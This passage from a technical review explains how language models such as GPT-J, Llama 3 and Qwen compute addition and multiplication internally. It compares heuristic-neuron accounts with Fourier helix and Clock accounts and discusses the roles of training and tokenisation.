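|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

When Qwen3.5-2B gets a product wrong but its last digit right, the error is mostly a multiple of 20. For 23 × 14, which is 322, a wrong answer of 302 or 342 would fit this pattern, but 312 or 332 would not. GPT-J's wrong answers in addition, by contrast, were mostly off by exactly ten.

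Qwen3.5-2B also tended to get the size of the answer right. Its wrong answers were off by an average of only 1.1%. Of the wrong digits, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one, though only the larger problems had these columns. So the model seems more likely to get the middle of the number wrong than its size or whether a digit is odd or even.

Wrong last digits also had the same parity as the correct ones in 89.8% of cases. But a match would be expected in 79.1% of cases just because three quarters of all products in the test are even and Qwen3.5-2B favours even last digits.

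Multiplication problems with more carries were harder in almost every size group, but the errors did not fit the noisy-carry model used for addition. That model predicts that errors concentrate where the carry is close to a whole number, which did not happen for products of two-digit numbers. The best fit of its formula to these products had an R² of −1.74, worse than predicting a constant error rate.

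Bolton and colleagues suggest that periodic representations preserve a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) better than the digit itself. A simple remainder rule would give the same result. In 23 × 14, the two numbers leave remainders of 3 and 2 when divided by 4. Multiplying those remainders gives 6, which leaves 2, so the answer must also leave 2. A number ending in 2 leaves a remainder of 2 exactly when its tens digit is even. Either a wave or a heuristic neuron could carry this information, so the errors alone don't favour either account.

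The pattern is also specific to the Qwen models. Bolton and colleagues point out that the Llama and Gemma models made so many mistakes that guessing could have hidden any such pattern. But accuracy isn't the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-2B kept the pattern on products of two three-digit numbers, where it was right only 26.5% of the time and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits matched.

### Learning to multiply four-digit numbers

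Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied longer products in a small transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer. They trained it from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers, with all digits written in reverse order, units first.

In this order, each digit of the answer depends on a column total. For 23 × 14, the totals are

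- units: 3 × 4 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1
- tens: 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 + 1 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1
- hundreds: 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, so write 3

With four-digit numbers, a digit in the middle of the answer depends on many pairs of digits far apart in the prompt. A network trained only on problems and answers got less than 1% of products right, although about 81% of individual digits were correct. It learned the first three digits it wrote and the last one, but never the four in between. A larger network with 12 layers did no better.

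Bai and colleagues also used a different training method, in which the examples at first included the written steps of long multiplication. They removed eight tokens of these steps after each pass through the data, until only the problem and the answer were left. The network then got 100% of new products right.

At each position, an attention head in the network's first layer mostly attends to one digit from each number, such as the 3 of 23 and the 4 of 14, and stores information about this pair in the residual stream at that position. When the network produces a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. Bai and colleagues describe these stored pairs as partial products.

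The head itself does not multiply, though. If it gives a share α of its attention to the first digit, its output is roughly

α × (vector for 3) + (1 − α) × (vector for 4)

This is a weighted sum, so the outputs for all pairs form a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from another. In this network, they form ten clusters, each containing a smaller copy of the overall shape. An output's position identifies the pair, but the network still has to compute the product, such as 12 from 3 and 4. The first layer's MLP is the most likely place for this step, because a linear probe can already read the column total fairly accurately after the second layer's attention, before the second layer's MLP.

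The network's representations of digits have a Fourier structure. In the final layer, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Waves with periods 2 and 5 produce this shape. Fits that also included a wave with period 10 and a constant had a median R² of 0.84 for the embeddings, 0.95 for the last MLP's output weights and 0.99 for the final layer.

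Those R² values are inflated because the fit uses six adjustable numbers to match ten values. Random values would give an R² of about 0.56 on average. The structure still appears real, and the network that failed to learn multiplication shows no obvious sign of it. But the final layer represents the digit the network is about to write, so its circles don't show that the network multiplied by adding angles. Bai and colleagues did not patch the waves to test their effect.

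They tested their explanation of the failure by training the two-layer network without written steps, but with a penalty for failing to predict the column totals from the second layer's attention heads. The network reached 99% accuracy, which is good evidence that ordinary training fails because it does not discover these totals.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distance between digits comes from writing numbers as a single line of text. In a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each step of long multiplication needs only nearby cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. The two explanations are compatible, because a language model receives numbers as a line of text and has to deal with the resulting distances.

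Neither the bag of heuristics nor the Clock fully describes Bai and colleagues' network. The network selects particular pairs of digits, stores them and combines them by column, which is far more orderly than a bag of independent rules. The Clock doesn't explain this routing of digits either. Multiplying two digits is a small step with only 100 possible inputs, so a lookup table would be enough.

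## What training and tokenisation contribute

Bai and colleagues' network could multiply only after a particular kind of training, so a network's method depends partly on how it learned. The small networks that Nanda and colleagues studied gradually replaced memorised answers with a trigonometric circuit. A language model might likewise start with separate rules and later replace them with an algorithm, or the reverse.

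### Heuristic neurons during training

Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a change in Pythia-6.9B, because its developers published checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. They examined a checkpoint every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the first at which the model did arithmetic well enough to study, to the final one at step 143,000.

Some of the final model's heuristic neurons already followed the same rule at the earliest checkpoint examined, and the share that did rose gradually during training.

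They then measured the circuit's faithfulness at each checkpoint, once with all of that checkpoint's heuristic neurons and once with only those it shares with the final model. On average, the shared neurons accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution. This percentage was probably lower at the earliest checkpoints, which share the fewest heuristic neurons with the final model.

Finally, they again removed the neurons whose rules match a problem. Removing 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, while removing randomly chosen important neurons lowered it much less.

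This is good evidence that Pythia-6.9B depends on its heuristic neurons from step 23,000 onward, and there is no sign that they replaced another mechanism later. But about a sixth of training was over by then. The experiments also tested only for neurons that follow rules, so they can't rule out a helix that developed earlier or at the same time. If the same neurons also helped to add angles, removing them would disrupt that computation too.

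No published study seems to have fitted the helix to the same checkpoints. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made related measurements on the number embeddings of their own transformer, which had about 300 million parameters. The strength of the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 rose smoothly throughout training, as did a linear probe's accuracy at reading the corresponding remainders. Rules and waves therefore both seem to form gradually, but the evidence comes from different models, and embeddings don't show how a model adds. It is still unknown which forms first.

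### Learning addition without general text

Zhou and colleagues tested what pretraining on general text contributes by training GPT-2-XL from random weights on only their addition questions. It answered 94.44% of new questions correctly, compared with 99.74% for the pretrained copy they had fine-tuned.

In the network trained from scratch, neither the embeddings nor the logits from the later layers had peaks at short periods. A network can therefore add small numbers fairly well without circles, but many of this network's answers were off by one, an error that circles help to prevent.

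GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, did much worse when trained from scratch, reaching 53.95% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues then gave it pretrained token embeddings, kept these fixed, and trained all the other layers from random weights. Accuracy rose to 100% in each of five runs, and the network learned much faster. The layers that do the adding started from random weights in both cases, so the pretrained embeddings must have made the difference.

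It is less certain that the waves in those embeddings were responsible, because pretrained embeddings differ from random ones in many other ways. Repeating the experiment with the waves filtered out would help settle this.

### Peaks without readable remainders

Fu and colleagues later showed that peaks in a spectrum are weaker evidence than they seem. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined, including transformers, language models with other designs, and older word embeddings such as GloVe.

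If you count how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text, the counts have peaks at the same periods as the embeddings, presumably because people write round numbers more often. An embedding could therefore have these peaks just because it reflects how common each number is.

Fu and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a linear probe has to predict a number's remainder from its embedding. They scored the probe with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

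κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A probe that guesses scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. They trained several kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using two optimisers (the procedures that adjust a network's weights), called Muon and AdamW. All the resulting embeddings had the peaks, but the scores for the last digit (T = 10) varied widely:

| Network | Muon | AdamW |
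|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | not reported | about 0% |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent alternatives to the transformer, and the LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM's peaks were even more prominent than the transformer's, and its score rose to 39% when Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let each layer add to the previous layer's output instead of replacing it. Word2vec, a classical method for making word embeddings, scored 29.3% on the same text.

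### Why a peak is not enough

A peak at period 10 shows that numbers with different last digits have different embeddings on average, but not how widely the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit scatter around their average. Fu and colleagues prove that a linear probe can't beat chance if an embedding has no power at period T or its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on). They also prove that an embedding can have any amount of this power while the probe still does barely better than chance.

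They illustrate this with an embedding that consists of a single value:

e(n) = 5 × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

| Number | B = 0.03 | B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 30.09 | 123 |
| 46 | 30.12 | 154 |
| 37 | 35.09 | 128 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 124 |

With B = 0.03, all numbers up to 999 that end in 6, and only those, have positions between 30 and 33, so a linear probe can read the last digit almost perfectly. With B = 31, the position of 36 is next to that of 40 and far from that of 46, and the best linear probe is right only about 11% of the time. The wave at period 10 is equally strong in both cases.

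Real embeddings have many dimensions, so a probe can look for directions in which the groups are easy to separate. What matters is the largest value, over all directions, of

(variance between the groups' averages) / (variance within the groups)

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but this ratio was about a hundred times lower for the LSTM. The LSTM's periodic signal was hidden by much larger variation among numbers with the same last digit.

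### Where readable remainders come from

To find out what in the text teaches a transformer about remainders, Fu and colleagues removed different kinds of information from its training. They used Muon each time and measured κ for the last digit:

| Change to the training | κ |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers can influence one another | 77.2% |
| Passages of only 64 tokens | 72.0% |
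| At most two numbers can influence one another | 53.0% |
| No number can influence another | 45.0% |
| Passages of only two tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped for a sequence from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number drawn at random, with the usual frequencies | about 0% |

The peaks remained after every change, even the last, which left only how often each number appeared. The remainders became readable only when numbers appeared in meaningful contexts. Both the surrounding words and other nearby numbers helped.

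Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned two of these transformers on addition with six and nine digits. The one trained on normal text learned much faster than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers. Both had the peaks, so peaks alone can't explain why pretrained embeddings helped GPT-2-small. Readable remainders are a likely reason, although the two transformers also differed in everything else a model learns about numbers from normal text.

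This doesn't overturn the earlier findings about large models. Linear probes for remainders at periods 2, 5 and 10 all scored above 98% in eight pretrained models, including GPT-2, GPT-2-XL, Llama-3-8B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Testing whether a model uses the remainders still requires interventions such as patching.

In Llama-3-8B, the probe for remainders after division by 7 did no better than chance, so a neuron with a rule about divisibility by 7 can't compute divisibility from the embedding with one weighted sum. Earlier layers would have to compute it, or the neuron would have to respond to particular numbers.

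### When a whole number is one token

Tokenisation affects whether training on addition itself produces circles. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on two kinds of sum, using tokens of up to three digits. In the first, each operand and the answer was a single token, as in 36 + 59 = 95. In the second, numbers had up to nine digits and so took up to three tokens each.

Every run with the longer numbers produced clear peaks and almost perfectly readable remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. With single tokens, the remainders were nearly unreadable, and the results depended on the optimiser and the random starting point. One AdamW run learned to answer new problems after a long delay, while another never did.

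Fu and colleagues explain the difference by what each token of the answer requires. In 204,536 + 310,759 = 515,295, the last three digits of the operands add up to 1,295, but the model has to write 295. Each token in a long answer is a remainder:

answer token = (first operand's token + second operand's token + carry) mod 1000

Waves whose periods divide 1,000, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit addition modulo 1,000. A sum that fits in one token never wraps around, so the task gives a model no reason to use circles rather than a line or a table of memorised answers. This also fits Zhou and colleagues' result with GPT-2-XL, whose training sums all had single-token answers.

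Results on six-digit addition also support this explanation. A tokeniser that splits numbers into groups of three digits led to the peaks and readable remainders, but one that made most numbers a single token did not. The readable remainders also depend on the number base. When Fu and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 15, the readable remainders were those for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16 there were none, which they attribute to the fact that any two smaller numbers that multiply to 16 share a factor.

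A model like Llama 3 could therefore have learned its circular representations of numbers from ordinary text, longer sums in its training data, or both. Single-token sums alone are unlikely to have produced them.

### When each digit is a token

Many models, including Mistral and Gemma, use a separate token for every digit. *Modular Arithmetic* argues that this matters more for the output than for the input. Given "347+231=", Llama 3 must produce 578 in one step, whereas Gemma produces only the 5 first. Like Qwen3-4B, Gemma must still account for carries from the later digits.

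Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, used linear probes to find out how far ahead models calculate when adding two three-digit numbers. They probed the residual stream just before the model wrote the answer. In Llama-3-8B, the probes could read all three digits of the sum with high accuracy. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, the probes could read the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well, but their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24% at every layer.

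Baeumel and colleagues propose that these models look only one digit ahead. For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so 1 carries into the hundreds. For 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units. A model that ignores the units cannot determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. Mistral and Gemma did have trouble with the first digit in such cases, both with a carry (246 + 155 = 401) and without one (256 + 142 = 398). They did well when the tens digits alone determined the carry.

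The exact prediction fits the results less well than it seems to. The tens digits can have 19 totals, and the model has to guess only when the total is 9, so Baeumel and colleagues predict 97.4% accuracy for the first digit. With no worked example in the prompt, Gemma reached 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. But the totals are not equally common, and 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, which lowers the prediction to about 95%. Gemma does better than that, so the units digits probably have some effect on its answer. The noisy carry estimate that Wen and colleagues describe, in which the units have a small influence, may be more accurate.

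Llama 3 has a similar weakness where one token ends and the next begins. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the model writes "223" first. A carry from the tens column passes through the hundreds, where 3 and 6 make 9, and changes the last digit of that first token. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on this digit dropped sharply for such sums, but not when the hundreds digits alone caused the carry. Larger tokens therefore make the carrying problem less frequent but don't remove it.

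Much less is known about how digit-level models compute each digit. *Modular Arithmetic* reports a short-lived tens circuit in Gemma 2 9B, mainly in layers 28 to 31, just after the operands reach the last position. This is consistent with a brief check for a carry. Levy and Geva found digit circles in Mistral, but no study seems to have sorted a digit-level model's neurons into heuristics or tested such a model for a sum helix. If the argument about remainders is right, these models should also use circles to compute sums, because each written digit is a sum modulo 10, but Fu and colleagues did not include single-digit tokens when they compared tokenisers.

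## How one neuron can be both a rule and part of a wave

Nikankin and colleagues describe neurons that follow simple rules, and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe neurons that follow waves. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The two descriptions can fit the same neuron, because the first group measured a neuron's output and the second measured its input. The groups also gave the models very different sums.

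### Different sums and different measurements

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama3-8B (in most detail), Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | GPT-J (in most detail), Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B |
| Operations | All four | Mainly addition |
| Operands | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 |
| Prompt | Only the sum, as in "36+59=" | An instruction, then the sum ("Output ONLY a number." for GPT-J and Pythia) |
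| GPT-J's accuracy on addition | 23% | 80.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on addition | 30% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy of the 8B Llama model on addition | 97% | 98.0% |
| What they measured in a neuron | Its activation, and the tokens its output vector promotes | Its preactivation |
| How they described it | With rules it either matches or doesn't | With a formula made of waves and straight lines |
| How they tested the description | Removing neurons whose rules match a problem | Replacing real preactivations with fitted ones |

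The prompt explains some of the gap in GPT-J's accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark also started with bare prompts, and their models did significantly better once the prompt included an instruction. Larger numbers probably explain some of the gap too, since all three models had more trouble with larger operands, even below 100. Neither study separates the two effects.

The range of numbers also affects which sums the helix can explain. Only about one in nine of the additions that Nikankin and colleagues could give GPT-J has both operands below 100. Even if GPT-J solved all of these, about half of its correct answers would still include a number of 100 or more. The helix doesn't cover those numbers, because GPT-J's vectors change abruptly at 100.

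The most detailed evidence for each account also comes from a different model. The published examples of rule neurons come from Llama3-8B, and the fitted preactivations come from GPT-J. When Nikankin and colleagues repeated their experiments on the other models, removing neurons by rule had a stronger effect in Llama3-70B than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. They suggest that larger, more modern models develop a more sophisticated bag of heuristics. The evidence for a sum helix is weaker in Llama than in the two older models, so the accounts may disagree partly because the models themselves differ.

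### How a threshold turns a wave into a rule

A neuron in GPT-J computes its preactivation and then applies a nonlinear function that mostly suppresses low values, which can turn a wave in the preactivation into a rule in the neuron's output. The argument here and in the next subsection is an inference from how the two studies define their measurements, and neither reports it as a result. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* contains a similar construction for modular addition.

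Suppose that a neuron's preactivation for a sum s is

cos(2π(s − 5)/10)

and that the neuron fires only when this value is above 0.85. The preactivation is 1 for sums that end in 5, 0.81 for sums that end in 4 or 6, and lower for all others. The neuron therefore fires for 95 but not for 94 or 96. Kantamneni and Tegmark's method would describe it as a wave of period 10, while Nikankin and colleagues' would describe it as a rule for results that end in 5.

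A wave of period 100 can produce a range in the same way. If the wave peaks at 95 and the threshold is 0.9, the neuron fires for sums from 88 to 102. It also fires from 0 to 2 and from 188 to 202. With operands up to 99, you would hardly notice these repeats, because 95% of the problems that make the neuron fire have a sum between 88 and 102. With operands up to 300, it would also fire around 295, 395 and so on, and would look less like a range and more like the digit template .9., which matches any number with a 9 in the tens place.

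Neuron 2919 in layer 31 of Llama3-8B looks like both a rule and part of a wave. Nikankin and colleagues labeled it .6. and .64 for addition. The ten number tokens it promotes most are 164, 163, 464, 363, 63, 063, 364, 963, 263 and 663. They all end in 63 or 64, as we would expect from a wave of period 100 that peaks between those two numbers. By contrast, the ten numbers that neuron 9208 promotes most are 250 to 259. A wave of period 100 can't explain that neuron, because it would promote numbers a hundred higher or lower just as strongly.

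A wave can get a rule label even without a sharp threshold. The labelling procedure ranks problems by how strongly the neuron promotes the right answer, then checks whether the top of the list fits the rule. A wave that peaks at 5 puts all sums ending in 5 at the top, so it matches the rule "the sum ends in 5" perfectly, and a 60% match would be enough. The neuron gets this label even though the wave is still at 81% of its maximum for sums ending in 4 or 6.

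This assumes that the nonlinear function removes the negative half of the wave. A gated neuron, as in the Llama models, can have a negative activation. If its output vector follows the same wave, the activation and the output value are both negative for sums that end in 0, so their product is as high as it is for sums that end in 5. The neuron then gets the label "divisible by 5" instead.

### How a rule contains waves

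The link also works in the other direction. Take a strict rule that is 1 when a sum ends in 5 and 0 otherwise. With d = s − 5, we can write it exactly as a sum of waves:

rule(s) = 0.1 + 0.2 × [cos(2πd/10) + cos(2πd/5) + cos(2πd/3⅓) + cos(2πd/2.5)] + 0.1 × cos(2πd/2)

Even a network that contained only strict last-digit rules would have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in its Fourier spectrum, so those peaks can't rule out a bag of heuristics.

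The period of 3⅓ is more informative because a strict rule makes it as strong as the period of 10. It is not among the peaks that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL's embeddings or that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J's number vectors. These models therefore probably don't represent last digits with ten separate, equally strong markers.

This says less about the neurons that compute the sum. The spectrum that Kantamneni and Tegmark published for neurons is of the preactivations, and a rule that a threshold creates appears only in the activations. The threshold also affects how strong each wave is. The table shows this for the neuron that peaks at 5, with the strength of each wave relative to the one with period 10:

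| Threshold | Fires for sums ending in | T = 10 | T = 5 | T = 3⅓ | T = 2.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 7 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 to 6 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.85 | 5 only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three neurons would get the label "ends in 5", but only the last one follows the rule strictly. If the activations had no peak at 3⅓, that would be evidence against strict last-digit rules but not against blurred ones. Rules and waves are therefore two ends of a scale, and a neuron's threshold helps determine where it falls.

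### Many neurons approximating one wave

A threshold can explain how a neuron turns a wave that varies with the sum into a rule, but not how the model produces that wave from the two operands. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that step in GPT-J.

In the Pizza algorithm, the MLP doubles the angle of the midpoint between the two numbers' points. Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input and confirmed that it does this. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the MLP's neurons do it in small transformers that add modulo 59.

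They found two regularities in the 512 neurons of their main network. Almost every neuron responds mainly to a single frequency. And if a neuron responds most strongly to a midpoint at angle φ, it writes to the circle at almost exactly 2φ. Adding up such neurons approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(x − φ)] × cos(y − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2x − y)

Here x is the angle of the midpoint, y is the position of a candidate answer, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result is highest when y equals 2x, the position of the correct sum. You can approximate an integral by adding up the areas of narrow rectangles under the curve, and each neuron in this network supplies one rectangle.

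A ring of ten neurons on the T = 10 circle illustrates the idea. Each neuron responds most when both operands end in a particular digit, and it favours the last digit of their sum. For 36 + 59, four of the ten neurons fire:

| Neuron responds most when both numbers end in | Activation for 36 + 59 | Last digit it favours most |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 7 | 1.12 | 4 |
| 8 | 1.12 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.69 | 8 |

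No neuron in the table gives 5 its highest score. But each one also raises the scores of the digits next to its top digit, and when you add up all four waves, 5 has the highest total, at 1.38 compared with 1.12 for both 4 and 6. If you labelled these neurons one at a time, each would seem to follow a rule about pairs of last digits, yet none of those rules applies to 36 + 59.

The integral describes Yip and colleagues' main network well. At each of its four main frequencies, the neurons' total was within 3% to 5% of the exact value. The regularities were less consistent across training runs. Of 151 networks with different random starting points, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and in 78 of those, the doubling of angles held closely for every main frequency.

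The study also shows that a network's logits can mislead researchers about its method. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the main network's logits and the Pizza formula 86%, even though the network uses the Pizza step. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker wave, at twice the main frequency, in most neurons. This second wave supports the right answer when the operands are opposite each other on the circle, which is where the Pizza algorithm is weak. So even if a sum circle in GPT-J kept its full size for such operands, the model could still be using a Pizza-like method.

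Nobody has shown that a language model's neurons form such a ring. Neuron 1463 in Llama3-8B doesn't fit the pattern, because it mostly promotes numbers that have the same remainder as an operand rather than the same remainder as the sum.

### Remainder rules as an algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* goes further and treats sets of remainder rules as the common principle behind the Clock and the Pizza. The idea comes from the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Many numbers meet one of these conditions, but only 10 meets both. Because 91 is 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 share no divisor other than 1, the two remainders always identify exactly one whole number below 91.

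A network can get remainder rules from waves. For addition modulo 66, a wave that repeats every six numbers has the same value for all sums with the same remainder after division by 6. A neuron that outputs only the positive part of this wave fires for three neighbouring remainders. If its bias, a constant added to the preactivation, is low enough, it fires for only one. With a separate neuron for each remainder, at several suitable frequencies, the network can find the answer by adding up the neurons' contributions to each possible answer's score.

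When the modulus is a prime such as 67, no wave fits into it exactly in this way. The neuron then fires on the numbers where its wave is high, a set the paper calls an approximate coset. The paper proves that neurons in the first hidden layer fire on such sets if each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency.

It also estimates how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random for addition modulo n, then with probability ρ the correct answer leads every other by more than δ times its own score, as long as

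m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, five frequencies are enough to give a lead of a tenth with 90% probability. This helps explain why small networks can work with so few waves.

The experiments support the single-wave assumption in many training settings. In networks with up to four layers and no attention, replacing every neuron's preactivation with fitted waves in a and b often left accuracy at 100%. In transformers, this worked only for the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in a + b. For addition modulo 66, networks tended to learn frequencies that divide the numbers into exact remainder classes, but they often learned only one such frequency alongside others that don't divide the numbers this way.

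This is good evidence that waves and remainder rules can be two descriptions of the same computation. It is weaker evidence for a universal algorithm, because the template requires only several frequencies and neurons that pick out different sets of numbers containing the answer. A model with many unrelated remainder rules could also fit that template. The paper also covers only networks that do just modular addition, where the size of the answer doesn't matter.

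### Features that tile a curve

A large language model's count of the characters on a line is a clearer case of one quantity with two descriptions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already on the current line.

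Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to this character count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and for most counts, two are active at once. Individually, the features look like range rules. But when the researchers averaged the model's internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a smooth, twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation along it.

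The ten features are spread out along this curve. Their strengths show where the count falls between two features, so ten features can reproduce all 150 points quite closely. You can describe the count as a set of active features or as a position on the curve. To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues replaced only the part of the vector in those six dimensions with the average for another count. This was enough to change where the model broke the line.

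The curve also has ripples. Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar and vectors for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, but the similarity rises again at still greater distances. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this in a simple simulation by packing many points into a few dimensions while keeping neighbours close together. A periodic pattern in a model's vectors can therefore be a by-product of limited space. Limited space is unlikely to fully explain the number helix, however, because it does not explain why the periods are exactly 2, 5 and 10.

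Gurnee and colleagues say that the two descriptions are only sometimes equivalent. They say the feature view carries a "complexity tax" because it breaks a simple shape into many pieces with many interactions. The geometric view avoids this, but it takes a lot of work and is easiest when researchers already know which quantity to look for.

The study did not test addition, but it makes one reading of Haiku's addition features more plausible. Features such as "about 36" might mark positions along a line, and features such as "ends in 6" might mark positions around a circle, just as the ten counting features mark positions along a curve. Lookup features for pairs of numbers are harder to explain this way because they describe how two quantities combine rather than the position of one quantity.

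### What the link leaves unexplained

Some rule neurons don't fire periodically. Neuron 12439 in Llama3-8B fires for subtractions with a result from 150 to 180. A neuron that followed a wave of period 100 would also fire for results 100 higher or lower, and one that applied a threshold to the helix's straight line would fire for every result above 150. A gated neuron could detect the range by multiplying two weighted sums, one positive above 150 and the other positive below 180. Both sums would need only the line, so neurons of this type could be common in a Llama model even if the helix's circles played no part in them.

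Other neurons are periodic, but their period is not one of the helix's four. Neuron 1647 fires for subtractions with a result divisible by 8. The ten numbers it promotes most, including 192, 384 and 96, are all multiples of 16. None of the helix's periods can separate multiples of 8 from other even numbers over the range that Nikankin and colleagues tested. A broader wave-based account could include such neurons, but the helix as Kantamneni and Tegmark define it does not.

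About 9% of the important neurons for each operator have no recognisable rule. Nikankin and colleagues suggest these might also belong to the bag of heuristics but respond to patterns we don't yet understand. That may be true, but it makes the account harder to disprove, since any neuron could follow a rule nobody has thought of.

The differences between operators are also hard to interpret. On a circle, subtraction uses the same four products of coordinates as addition, with some signs reversed, and a neuron that detects results ending in 5 should be useful for both operations. A single wave-based mechanism could therefore share many neurons between them. But Nikankin and colleagues found that a substantial share of the important neurons differ between operators. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix on subtraction of 23, but they did not examine which neurons GPT-J uses for it.

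The threshold argument is weakest for Llama, where most of the labelled neurons come from, because the argument depends on each neuron having one preactivation and Llama's gated neurons have two.

Even in GPT-J, the waves leave much unexplained. The fitted preactivations give only about 75% of the performance of the real ones. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced some neurons' activations with averages, the correct answer's logit rose on average while accuracy fell. They suspect the replacement helps some problems much more than others, but they didn't investigate further.

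They also found that many neurons promote answers in a pattern with a period of about 200, longer than any period in the helix. They think it may help to separate numbers below 100 from those above. But the possible answers run only from 0 to 198, so one cycle covers them all, and a neuron that simply favoured a broad range of answers would produce much the same pattern.

### What each side makes of the other

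Neither group claims to have explained everything. Nikankin and colleagues call the Fourier features that Zhou and colleagues found "only a partial view". They add that other kinds of features are involved, along with "heuristics relying on these features", so they allow that rules might be built from waves. They wrote this before the helix account appeared.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the rule account as a claim that models use heuristics in specific neurons "rather than a definite algorithm". They argue for a definite algorithm but write that the Clock could be "one method of an ensemble". They cite Yip and colleagues' work as an example of the many ways to implement the low-level details, and they expect models with different sizes or tokenisation to use other methods.

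Later work on heuristic neurons has not settled the question. Naganna and colleagues list geometric representations among the alternative explanations of arithmetic, but they apply only the rule labels in their experiments.

### What counts as an algorithm

The two groups disagree partly because they use the word "algorithm" differently. Nikankin and colleagues contrast heuristics with "robust" algorithms, such as the column addition that children learn, and regard a model's mistakes as a sign that it lacks one. Kantamneni and Tegmark call a procedure an algorithm if it has definite steps, from two operand helices to a sum helix to an answer. They hold that GPT-J uses such a procedure even though it gets a fifth of the sums wrong, and they look for the cause of these errors in how it reads out the answer.

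The word "heuristic" is just as flexible. If it means a simple cue that can't give the whole answer, then a single wave is a heuristic too. For example, a wave of period 10 determines only the last digit. Even if each part of a model is a heuristic, the parts may together carry out an algorithm.

Accuracy can't distinguish a bag of heuristics from a Fourier algorithm. A set of remainder rules can give the right answer every time, as the Chinese remainder theorem shows, and a Clock with imprecise angles makes mistakes. The order of computation doesn't help much either. Neurons within one MLP are unordered, even in a network that adds angles, because their outputs are summed. Across layers, later neurons use the results of earlier ones in both accounts.

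A more useful way to distinguish an algorithm from a bag of heuristics is by whether the neurons share an intermediate quantity. In an algorithm, the model would compute a quantity such as the angle of a + b in the same way for every pair of numbers, and later neurons would all use it. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron would detect its own pattern, with no common quantity connecting them. If there is a common quantity, changing it should change the answer predictably for any sum. The sum helix in GPT-J largely meets this condition, but the evidence in Llama is more mixed.

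A stricter definition would also require the neurons that compute the quantity to follow a common plan. One test for such a plan is how much computation it takes to verify an explanation, a measure Yip and colleagues take from earlier work by Jason Gross and colleagues. If you can check an explanation only by running the network on every input, you haven't explained anything. The account by Yip and colleagues passes because a single relation connects each neuron's input angle to its output angle. They used this relation to calculate an upper bound on the MLP's error from its weights alone, although the bound was about ten to twenty times larger than the actual error.

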